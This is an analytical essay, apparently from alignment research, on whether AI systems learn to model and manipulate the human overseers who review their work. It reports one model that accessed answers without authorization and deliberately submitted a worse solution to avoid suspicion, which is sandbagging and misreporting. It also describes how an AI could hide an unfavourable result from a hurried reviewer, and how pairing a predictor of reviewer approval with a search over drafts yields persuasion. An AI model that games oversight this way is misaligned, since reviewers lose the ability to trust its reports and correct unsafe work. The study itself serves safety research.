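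In one example, Claude Mythos came closer to modeling a human overseer. It had gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was predicting what would make a reviewer distrust its work. But it could have learned that perfect scores attract attention from accounts of people caught cheating on exams, rather than from feedback.

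## What language models learn about people from pretraining

People wrote most of the text that developers use for pretraining, and what they wrote depended on what they knew, what they wanted and whom they were writing for. A model that can infer these things from the start of a passage will be better at predicting the rest. This applies to most of the text, not just the tiny part about people caught cheating. If pretraining teaches models to make these inferences, an AI may have a good model of people before anyone gives it feedback or a research task.

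### How predicting text rewards knowledge of its author

Suppose a model has to predict the last word of "At the center of the universe lies the" in an old book on astronomy. A follower of Ptolemy would write "earth" and a follower of Copernicus "sun". Modern astronomy doesn't help, because both answers are wrong. The model has to infer what the author believed, perhaps from how he described the planets a few pages earlier.

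In pretraining, the penalty for each word is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose half of the books containing this sentence take each side. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, and its penalty is 1 bit. A model that infers the author's side correctly 90 percent of the time, and gives that side's word a probability of 0.9, has an average penalty of

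−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Inferring the author's belief therefore reduces the prediction loss on this one word by about 0.53 bits. Over an enormous number of passages, the training algorithm adjusts the network toward whatever produces such reductions. An author's mood and intended readers also affect what comes next, so inferring them improves prediction too. For example, a complaint to a landlord continues differently from a thank-you note, even if both begin by describing the same kitchen.

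### Yudkowsky's predictors and janus's simulators

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to argue that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He was responding to people who thought a model trained on human text could never become smarter than the humans who wrote it. For example, anyone with a calculator can multiply two primes and post the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factor the product to predict the primes.

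He makes the same point about mistakes. A person makes errors without trying, but predicting which error she'll make requires knowing her in some detail. In his most extreme example, someone invents the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that hears the first three, has perhaps read the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20 percent. Being able to play her convincingly wouldn't mean that this mind was only as smart as she is. He didn't think the models of 2023 were at this level.

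This part of his argument bears most on overseers because it implies that pretraining rewards a model for predicting people's errors wherever they appear in text.

Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* contrasted it with "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. "Simulators" compares a language model to the laws of physics. On this view, the network learns the rules by which text tends to continue, and applying those rules to a prompt produces characters, much as physics produces people. A character may have goals, but those goals aren't part of the rules, and the same network will continue a story about the character's enemy just as readily.

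Yudkowsky and janus both think a good predictor can be more capable than any of the people it learned from, and both imply that it learns a great deal about people. Yudkowsky pictures the predictor as a mind studying the writer from outside, and he would be surprised if it thought as humans do. In janus's picture, by contrast, the predictor's knowledge of people takes effect through whichever character the prompt calls up. If janus is right, an honest colleague and a con artist played by the same network would draw on the same knowledge of a reviewer, so it matters a lot which character is doing the research.

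Yudkowsky wrote that a GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. Some commenters thought the comparison made no sense, and one replied that human brains also spend their time predicting, so the two tasks have no clear order of difficulty. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to rebut the claim that imitating humans caps a model at human ability. A more important objection here is that we can infer very little about what a real network will learn from what a perfect predictor would need. For example, a perfect predictor of the internet would break strong encryption whenever somebody posted a worked example. Yudkowsky's argument shows that pretraining rewards knowledge of people, but only experiments can show how much of that knowledge models acquire.

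If language models learn a lot about people from pretraining, the question of whether alignment research requires a model of people is partly moot, because an AI built from an ordinary language model would have one anyway.

### Recognizing reviewers from their writing

The newest evidence concerns people who judge research. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, and asked who wrote each one. The reviews had never been public, and the models had no internet access and no list of the 3,342 reviewers. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models tested, named the right person for 55 percent of the reviews, compared with 22 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent for the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's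 public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose to 76 percent. The highest possible score was 84 percent, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

Since the reviews were private, the models can't simply have memorized them. Their success seems to depend on how much of a person's other writing they saw in training. Desai and colleagues gave each model a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified 69 percent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in that forum over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by users with no such activity. This evidence about pretraining is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect the companies' training data. In one large public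 collection of text, the number of times a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference correlated at only 0.31 with how often Fable 5.2 recognized that person.

A model can recognize a reviewer without knowing much about how she thinks. In a separate set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer 80 percent of the time when she had cited her own work and 17 percent of the time when she hadn't. The subject matter can also narrow the possibilities. Given five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language processing, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12 percent of the papers. This rose to 53 percent with the title and abstract, and 76 percent with the full text. So the topic explains a good part of the success on papers, but not all of it.

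In another experiment, which comes closer to prediction, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and had it write two comments in that user's style. They then asked it who had written the comments. Opus 5.5 recognized the target in at least one imitation for 45 percent of the 166 accounts that it had called familiar and had already identified from real comments. It recognized none of the 149 accounts that it had neither called familiar nor identified. A username and a forum can therefore be enough for a model to reproduce something of how a person writes. However, the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it may only have recognized its own stereotype of the user.

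None of this shows that Fable 5.2 could predict what a reviewer would overlook. To test that, researchers would have to give it a reviewer's name and a paper of known quality, and see whether it predicted the reviewer's verdict better than someone who knew only the paper's quality.

### Guessing the traits of strangers

Models can also infer a good deal about writers they have never encountered. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first comprehensive study of how well pretrained language models infer personal attributes from text. They found that models could do this on a scale not previously possible, and that text-anonymizing software did not prevent it.

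*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) works through an example in which someone never states their city or age. They complain about traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", mention a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, and remember coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The word "roundabout" and the mall fit the Gulf region, and Industrial Area is a well-known district of Doha. A child at school in 2010 would be roughly 28 to 33 today.

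A reviewer's comments on a report presumably reveal traits like her age and nationality, but these only place her in a group. An AI that infers that its reviewer is a physicist in her fifties may guess which notation she prefers, but not that she skips appendices. Digital twins based only on demographic facts have the same weakness.

An AI with internet access can also look up information about people that it didn't learn in pretraining. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web to identify the people behind pseudonymous profiles on the forum Hacker News. The paper reports that the agent does this with high precision, and that the same work would take a human investigator hours. Such an agent may use skills from pretraining to infer things about a person from their text, and then search for facts about them.

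### Tests of theory of mind

A model can match a text to its author without representing what anyone believes, so researchers also test models for theory of mind.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The models played the employee, and the employer was a computer algorithm that adapted to the employee's choices over 150 rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played. Of several mathematical descriptions of how a player might choose, the one that fit GPT-5 best was "influence play", in which the player anticipates how its own behavior will change what the employer expects. This description reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but not how often it switched between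 working and shirking.

Older models did worse by default, but GPT-4.1 reached the human level when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against three increasingly sophisticated algorithms, GPT-5 beat the human average against each. It did better as its opponent became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse.

These results are weaker evidence about human overseers than they look. In rock-paper-scissors, people had at most three seconds for each move, and the models didn't play against people. GPT-5 learned about the employer from dozens of rounds of immediate feedback, which an AI researcher wouldn't get if its reports were reviewed monthly. The experiment does show that a model can adapt to an inspector and account for how the inspector is adapting to it.

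Sohail and colleagues used games because models might pass the older tests by recognizing their format. In the best known, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts an object in one place, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the child taking the test has to say where Sally will look. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a broader set of tests that James Strachan and colleagues gave to people and language models in 2024. These tests covered false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and social blunders. Around the same time, Winnie Street and colleagues reported that models performed as well as adults on questions about what one person thinks another believes.

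The internet contains many versions of the Sally-Anne story. To rule out memorization, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new ones, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that models failed when he made trivial changes to the stories, such as putting the object in a transparent bag, where anyone could see it. Later work traced many of these errors to the models' poor grasp of physical situations, which they had learned about only from text, rather than to a failure to represent beliefs.

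Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, designed a game unlike the old stories. Two copies of a model have to pick the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "dough", "anchor", "galley" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "galley" is the natural choice, because a galley is a ship's kitchen. If the baker knows the sailor's job but the sailor doesn't know the baker's, both should pick "anchor". If neither knows the other's job, both should pick "time", which is unrelated to either job.

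Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when at least one player knew the other's job. Most of the other models, many of them small, chose the expected word in only 20 to 30 percent of the games in which just one player knew. Typically, the player who knew more failed to account for its partner knowing less. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. It may also have had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate the word lists. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that the best models only recognize familiar stories, though they make that view more plausible for small models.

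### What happens during pretraining itself

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lot of training after pretraining, so their results don't show which stage produced the ability. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examines pretraining directly, using two families of open models whose developers saved copies during training.

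In one of their 192 passages, David stores wine in the garage, and while he's out, Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge". For much of pretraining, the models did no better than chance on the full test. The two larger models in the Olmo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, improved late in the main stage. The smallest Olmo 2 model didn't, and neither did any model in the Pythia family, which had about a tenth as much training text. So the ability required both a large enough network and a lot of text.

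It was also rather shallow. When the last sentence was "David goes to get the wine from the", the same two models did worse than chance, although David's belief hadn't changed. They had apparently learned that "thinks" often introduces a mistake. The 13-billion-parameter model even leaned toward the garage when the sentence was about what Marta thinks, even though Marta had moved the wine herself. Later training improved its answers to the sentence without "thinks", but didn't correct its tendency to treat "thinks" as a sign of error.

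This is the most direct evidence on what pretraining does, and it is mixed. The models learned something about beliefs from predicting text, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, but part of what they learned was a rule about a verb. Both reduce the penalty, and a network will learn a shortcut if it works often enough. These models are also tiny by current standards. Performance rose with size and data, so the largest models may rely on such shortcuts far less, but nobody outside the companies that build them can run the same test on them.

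Centaur, Binz and colleagues' model of human choices, is similarly limited as evidence because it was further trained on psychology experiments, so its accuracy doesn't show how much it had already learned from pretraining. A model can also match people's choices without reaching them as people do, a point Sohail and colleagues make about comparisons between humans and language models in general. This is a serious problem for using Centaur as a theory of the mind, but not for the argument about overseers, because an AI can predict a reviewer's mistakes without thinking as the reviewer does.

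### When a model has knowledge that it doesn't show

A model may represent something about a person without acting on it, so finding the representation doesn't show that it affects the model's behavior. It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a model has no information about a person because none appears in its output.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column, from which it named her. It also named her from a film review, a genre she had never published in, and from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Its explanations were often nonsense, so it couldn't reliably describe whatever it had learned about her style. Opus 4.7 also identified Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, from a text he had written as a joke for a small audience.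 After he removed a paragraph about a card game he had published code for, it still named him six times out of six.

The ability to identify authors from their writing seemed to vanish when Anthropic released Opus 4.8. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the new version refused much more often and never guessed correctly, although 4.7 had often succeeded with the same writing. Commenters disagreed about why. Some thought the model still had the ability from pretraining, but later training had taught it to deny this. Others thought it had become worse at this and several other tasks. One commenter reported that Opus 4.8 had recognized them from 500 words on one occasion and failed on another, even with twenty guesses.

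Whatever happened to Opus 4.8, the ability returned within months. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 refused fewer than 2 percent of the texts that Desai and colleagues gave them. A developer who had tested only Opus 4.8 might have concluded that the company's models knew little about individual writers.

Only a model's behavior can show that it uses what it represents. In the LLaMa2Chat experiment, altering the chatbot's representation of a user's social status changed its travel advice. The feedback experiments with gullible users show the same kind of effect. In the word game, however, the prompt specified exactly what the models' partners knew, and most of the models failed to use this information.

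### From people in general to particular overseers

An AI working in a laboratory would rarely need to identify its overseers from their prose, because their names are on the messages they send and the code they approve. In an early trial, Desai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had used the account holder's email address to work out who had written a text. They ran most of their experiments another way to prevent this. Overseers who wanted to stay anonymous could have a second AI rewrite their comments, but this would help only if nothing else in the AI's surroundings revealed their names. When the researchers tested rewriting on private reviews by some of their own group, two models' accuracy at identifying who wrote them fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent.

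So the AI can usually identify a person, and how much it knows about her matters more. It seems to know very little about most people. Opus 4.7 did not identify Piper's friends who publish nothing under their own names, although for one of them it guessed two close friends from the same chat channel, apparently because it had learned how that group writes. Alignment researchers are unusually exposed because so many of them argue in public, and the rest may share habits of argument with those colleagues.

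Overseers' published writing shows what they believe and which arguments they accept, but much less about the errors they don't notice. A reviewer who skims long reports seldom writes about it, and may not realize she does it. Public peer review may be a partial exception, because a model could learn what particular reviewers missed when a paper, its reviews and a later correction are all online. None of these experiments tested whether any model has learned this.

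A good general model of people can therefore fairly be called unavoidable in a large AI trained on general text, unless the developer changes the training data, for example by filtering out text about people. It helps predict nearly every document, and the best models now show it in games that don't resemble the old tests. For overseers who have published a lot, some knowledge of them as individuals seems nearly as hard to avoid. But pretraining rewards a detailed model of where they err only to the extent that the errors leave traces in text. An AI that works with the same reviewers for months could learn the rest from which of its reports they send back.

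## Whether predicting people can be separated from manipulating them

The argument's third premise is that an AI that knows which reports a reviewer will approve, however it learned this, can use that knowledge to manipulate her. But the ability to predict something often exists without the ability to influence it, and the reverse is also true. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without being able to delay it, and a con artist can succeed with a trick he learned by rote. Whether an AI that does research could have one ability without the other depends on what manipulation is and what abilities it requires.

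### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means giving someone relevant facts and sound reasons and letting her weigh them. Coercion means taking away her acceptable options, for example by threatening her. It leaves her reasoning intact and even relies on it, since she has to see that giving in is the best choice left.

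The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides theories of manipulation roughly into three groups. Some theories define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, but if it covers every influence that isn't rational, it includes dressing up for a job interview. Others define manipulation as trickery, which gives someone a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This fits Iago, who tricks Othello into jealousy, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a phone, because the parent knows what is happening. A third group defines manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion, which covers the nagging but not Iago's trickery. Some philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and others think no definition will cover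 everything people call manipulation.

In the argument about overseers, manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, typically without their knowledge, though they may notice some forms, such as nagging. Deception, which aims to give someone a false belief, is a special case. Neither requires false statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about recent crashes that really happened.

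Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training, but it may never learn to act on it. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves some objective. They admit that nobody agrees on how to measure this.

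Intent is the hardest axis to apply to a machine. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever gets people to buy the most. It may arrive at tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether the algorithm manipulates anyone, but the argument about overseers doesn't depend on the answer, because a reviewer who is misled approves the same bad work whether or not the AI intended to mislead them.

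### A true report for a hurried reviewer

Suppose an AI tests a safety method on ten models, and the method fails only on the largest. The AI knows that its reviewer reads the summary and skims the rest, so it opens with "The method worked on nine of ten models" and identifies the model that failed only in a table on page 31. The reviewer assumes the failure was bad luck and approves the method for the company's next model, which will be even larger.

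The report looks like rational persuasion because every sentence in it is true and relevant, and it involves no threat or pressure. If the AI meant her to think that the failure was random, it deceived her without saying anything false. Under the trickery theory, this would still be manipulation even if she had formed no belief about the failure, because a person's attention is faulty when too much of it goes to things that matter less for their decision.

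Something had to go on page 31 of the AI's report, but that doesn't justify choosing the order because of where she stops reading. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people by the way a choice is presented, similarly argue that every choice has to be presented somehow. A surgeon, for example, has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, although patients seem more willing to have one with 90 percent survival than one with 10 percent mortality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

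The philosopher Alan Strudler suggested that influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of how it works. A practical test is to imagine that the AI discloses its method. Suppose it puts a failure on page 31 of a report because the reviewer rarely reads that far. If it added a note saying so, she would turn to page 31 and the trick would fail. If it instead put the failure in the first sentence because she rarely reads much further, a note saying so would change nothing. The test misses nagging, which works in plain sight, but it works well for reports. Both versions of the report rely on the same fact about the reviewer, which an AI can use either to exploit her haste or to make up for it.

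### What manipulation takes besides a model

To manipulate someone deliberately, a system needs a model that predicts how she will react, a way to produce and compare many possible messages, and a channel for reaching her. These give it the capacity to manipulate. It also needs an aim that makes it favor messages for their effect on her rather than for their accuracy, which turns the capacity into a disposition.

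Maia, the chess program that predicts human moves, has a model of its target but doesn't use it to provoke blunders. The website algorithm has a search, a channel and an aim, but hardly any model, because it finds what works by trial and error. Manipulation therefore doesn't strictly require a model, but having one saves a lot of trial and error. A company can test a thousand web pages on a million visitors, but an AI that tried a thousand reports on one reviewer would soon lose her trust.

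An AI also doesn't need a very personal model of someone to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), training and prompting AIs to persuade increased their persuasiveness more than tailoring messages to the individual did.

An AI that does research can write and compare many drafts as part of its job, and people read what it sends them. If its training rewards approval, it may also have something like an aim to influence those readers. A model of its overseers may then be the only thing it lacks to be able to manipulate them.

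### How a search turns a predictor into a persuader

Let P(approve | *m*) be a predictor's estimate of the chance that a reviewer approves a message *m*. By itself, the predictor only returns a number. But a short program can generate many messages, get an estimate for each, and send

argmaxₘ P(approve | *m*)

which is the message with the highest estimate. The predictor is the same as before and still has no aim. The program supplies the aim through what it selects for, and the two together make a persuader.

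To see how much the search adds, suppose that the approval chances of possible drafts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a draft picked at random has a 50 percent chance on average. The program writes *n* drafts independently, and the predictor ranks them perfectly. The chance that all of them have approval chances below *x* is *x*ⁿ, so the chance that the best one exceeds *x* is 1 − *x*ⁿ. The expected approval chance of the best draft is then

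∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ⁿ) d*x* = 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

With nine drafts, approval is 90 percent. Most of the gain comes from the first few drafts, since four give 80 percent and going from nine to ninety-nine adds only nine points. A predictor that ranks drafts at random leaves approval at 50 percent however many there are. One that ranks all nine correctly half the time, and at random otherwise, gives 70 percent.

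Higher approval isn't always a sign of manipulation. If the nine drafts describe different experiments and the reviewer is a good judge, the draft she is most likely to approve will usually be a good one. Suppose instead that all nine describe the same flawed experiment, which she should reject. An expert who can judge the work but doesn't know which wording misleads her has no basis for choosing among the drafts, and his pick has a 50 percent chance of approval. A system that knows exactly how the wording affects her reaches 90 percent. The 40-point difference comes entirely from the kind of information that I(*M*;*Y*|*Q*) measures, which is information about her verdict beyond what the work's true quality provides.

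A better reviewer reduces the harm from picking the draft she is most likely to approve. If her chance of approving the flawed experiment ranges only from 0 to 10 percent, depending on the wording, picking this way from nine drafts raises that chance from an average of 5 percent to 9 percent.

Developers already combine a predictor with a search when they train a model against a reward model, as Wen and colleagues did for their reading task. The reward model is the predictor, and training searches for answers it scores highly.

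One might hope to avoid the problem by never adding a search to a predictor of people. This is harder with a language model, because the same network predicts text and writes it. Someone could give it the words "The reviewer approved the following report" and let it continue. If it predicts well, it will write the kinds of report that she approves, each about as often as it occurs among approved reports. With the same even spread of approval chances *q*, the expected approval chance of what it writes is

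∫₀¹ *q*² d*q* / ∫₀¹ *q* d*q* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

This is effectively the same as choosing the better of two drafts, even though the system wrote only one. A predictor that can only return probabilities is safer in this respect.

### Closeness in design space

The best-known statement that prediction and manipulation are hard to separate comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space here means all the possible versions of an AI, arranged so that similar designs lie near each other. Kumar and Garrabrant were discussing the risk from bugs. Developers who make a coding mistake, or misunderstand what they are building, may end up with a design close to the one they intended, so the nearby designs need to be safe too. An AI with a good psychological model of people can work out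 which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook, so a faulty version of it could do more harm.

For example, suppose developers change the nine-draft program so that it estimates how likely the reviewer is to misunderstand each draft and sends the one with the lowest estimate. If a programmer gets one sign wrong, the program will send the draft the reviewer is most likely to misunderstand. The same bug in an assistant that prefers short drafts would only produce long reports.

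A commenter on the essay thought the claim sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined a police data scientist who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can concentrate on those. The commenter argued that surely nobody would tell the data scientist to stop because the model is too close to one that attempts the perfect crime.

The commenter is right about this model. It has no search process, no channel for influencing people and no aim, and it uses only a few recorded facts about each crime. A thief might learn from it that the police rarely solve bicycle thefts, but he would still have to commit the theft himself. By contrast, an AI that does alignment research already writes the drafts and sends them. How close prediction is to manipulation depends on what else the system contains. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim is therefore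 too general, but it is plausible for the systems the argument concerns. Garrabrant has since said that he cares more about whether overseers can observe the difference between prediction and manipulation.

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider whether predicting people could give a system goals by accident. To predict people who pursue goals, a system may have to search for good ways to pursue those goals, and this search could produce a part of the system with goals of its own. They think human models make this only slightly more likely.

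### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's analogy about cars suggests a closer connection between predicting people and manipulating them. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars and isn't a few alterations away from one that drives blue cars, even if it has never driven a blue car. He was talking about abilities in general, which he thought people imagine as separate because they don't know what the abilities have in common. He allowed that developers could try to build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but they couldn't expect it to lack the ability.

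The analogy with driving red and blue cars is weak for an AI that only predicts, because those two tasks have almost everything in common, while predicting a reviewer and manipulating her share only the model of her. The analogy is much stronger for an AI researcher, which also searches, for example for experiments that would tell two hypotheses apart. Yudkowsky thinks of hard problems in general as searches for outputs that score highly on some measure. If the measure changes from how informative an experiment is to how likely the reviewer is to approve a report, the AI can use much of the same machinery to search for persuasive reports, provided its model of the reviewer is good enough to score them.

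Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or about the separate brain areas for sight and hearing, he said, would expect any thinking creature to have both senses. So the analogy can't show which abilities belong together, and we have to look at their parts to find out.

### Predicting verdicts and changing them

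A predictor can be accurate about the reports it has seen and still be wrong about which changes to a report would win approval. Suppose half of all reports come from careful teams and half from careless ones. The reviewer approves 80 percent of the careful teams' reports and 20 percent of the careless teams'. Careful teams include an appendix 90 percent of the time, and careless teams 10 percent of the time. She then approves 74 percent of the reports that have an appendix and 26 percent of those that don't, so a predictor that looks only for an appendix does quite well. But if she ignores appendices, adding one doesn't cause her to approve a report, and a careless team that adds one still has a 20 percent chance of approval.

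This gives the reviewer only limited protection. The predictor went wrong because it used a single feature of the report. If it uses the whole text, and the reviewer sees nothing else, it has no hidden cause to confuse with the text's effect. It may still be wrong about texts unlike any it has seen, and a search tends to find those texts. If an error makes a bad message look persuasive, it also moves that message to the top of the list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI planning, where a search finds "false treasures" that exist only in the system's model of the world. A persuader built on an imperfect predictor will therefore often do worse than *n*/(*n* + 1) when it uses a new kind of message.

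However, it can improve by experimenting. Each verdict on a report an AI chose to send is evidence about the effect of that choice, much like the sales figures the website algorithm learns from.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a powerful predictor that has no aim, as the core of a design they call Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting agents from being an agent. The predictor is supposed to forecast people's plans and deceptions, as well as the effects of its own answers. It could therefore have a very good model of a reviewer, but it should have no stake in how she responds.

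They try to achieve this partly through how they present the training data. The predictor learns from most texts only that somebody made a claim. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data records that the company said so, and the predictor has to judge separately whether the product is safe. This is meant to keep the predictor from adopting goals that people express in writing or answering with whatever a person would say.

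The other main requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, which must not reward or select a version of the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Feedback training violates this requirement when it rewards a model for a reviewer's reaction. Scientist AI does any searching or acting in separate code that people can audit. The predictor also estimates the risk of harm from each proposed action or answer, and the system withholds those that are too risky.

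Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favors some over others, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires a rare pattern of coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never responds to consequences. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. But the theorem doesn't establish how small either number is, and so far the method for preparing the data is only a set of requirements.

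Their argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single misleading answer might be enough to get a bad proposal past a tired reviewer. They also state that their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the predictor as part of an agent, or from misusing it. The nine-draft program could use an honest predictor just as well as a dishonest one. The program might even work better with Bengio and colleagues' predictor, because they want it to predict the effects of actions rather than just correlations.

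### Which kinds of separation survive

Predicting people is conceptually distinct from manipulating them, because a system can model a person without aiming to influence them, searching for ways to do it, or having a channel to reach them. The two can also be separated in architecture if one component returns only probabilities and other code decides what to do with them. A language model that both predicts the reviewer and writes to her has no such boundary. Developers can restrict what it sends, but they can't keep its model of her from influencing what it writes, because the same network predicts and writes.

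Training can separate the two in the sense that a model can keep the capacity to manipulate people without the disposition to do it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of talking people into a position on public policy. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies contained one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 percent did. The model's capacity was the same in both cases, but it still manipulated people in some replies when nobody had told it to. The 8.8 percent figure also measures only disposition, and Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses these tactics doesn't consistently predict how well it succeeds.

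Prediction is hardest to keep separate from manipulation when someone can modify the system later. Anyone who has a good predictor of a reviewer and a program that writes drafts can connect the two in a few lines of code, however the predictor was trained. Developers can restrict access to the predictor and check the code around it, which may work well while people write that code. But an AI that does alignment research also writes code, and if it can query a model of its reviewer, it could connect that model to a draft-writing program itself.

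## What experiments show about prediction and persuasion

If knowledge of a person gives an AI power over them, an AI should persuade people better when it knows more about them. Researchers have tested this by giving a language model facts about the people it talks to, then checking whether it changes their minds more than it does without those facts. These experiments mostly measure all persuasion, including honest argument, so a large effect doesn't mean that the AI bypassed anyone's reasoning.

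### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans hold ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some debated another participant and others debated GPT-4. In half of the debates, the experimenters told the opponent the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

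People had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 22 percent, which could easily be chance. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

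The 81 percent compares GPT-4 with people, so it doesn't show how much the six facts about a person add. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts, and the odds were 1.81/1.22 ≈ 1.49 times as high with them. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but its *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, which raised the *P* value from 0.04 to 0.07. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3 percent decrease in the odds to a 128 percent increase. Salvi and colleagues now say that this comparison alone can't conclusively establish that personalization helped.

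There is some older evidence that personalization makes AI-written messages more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total, in which messages ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile were more influential than messages it hadn't matched.

### Personalization compared with other methods

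The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger, with 76,977 British adults. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The experimenters personalized the conversations in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it into the model's prompt, trained models on conversations labeled with such information and nine demographic and political facts, and used the same information to choose among the model's possible replies. None of these methods raised persuasion by more than one point.

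| Change | Added persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a predictor of attitude change (open models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal information added about a twentieth of the usual effect.

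Choosing replies with a predictor is a working version of the nine-draft program. At each turn, the model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much people's views would change, picked the reply with the largest predicted change. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. So an AI better at predicting people's reactions can influence them more, as the argument about overseers assumes.

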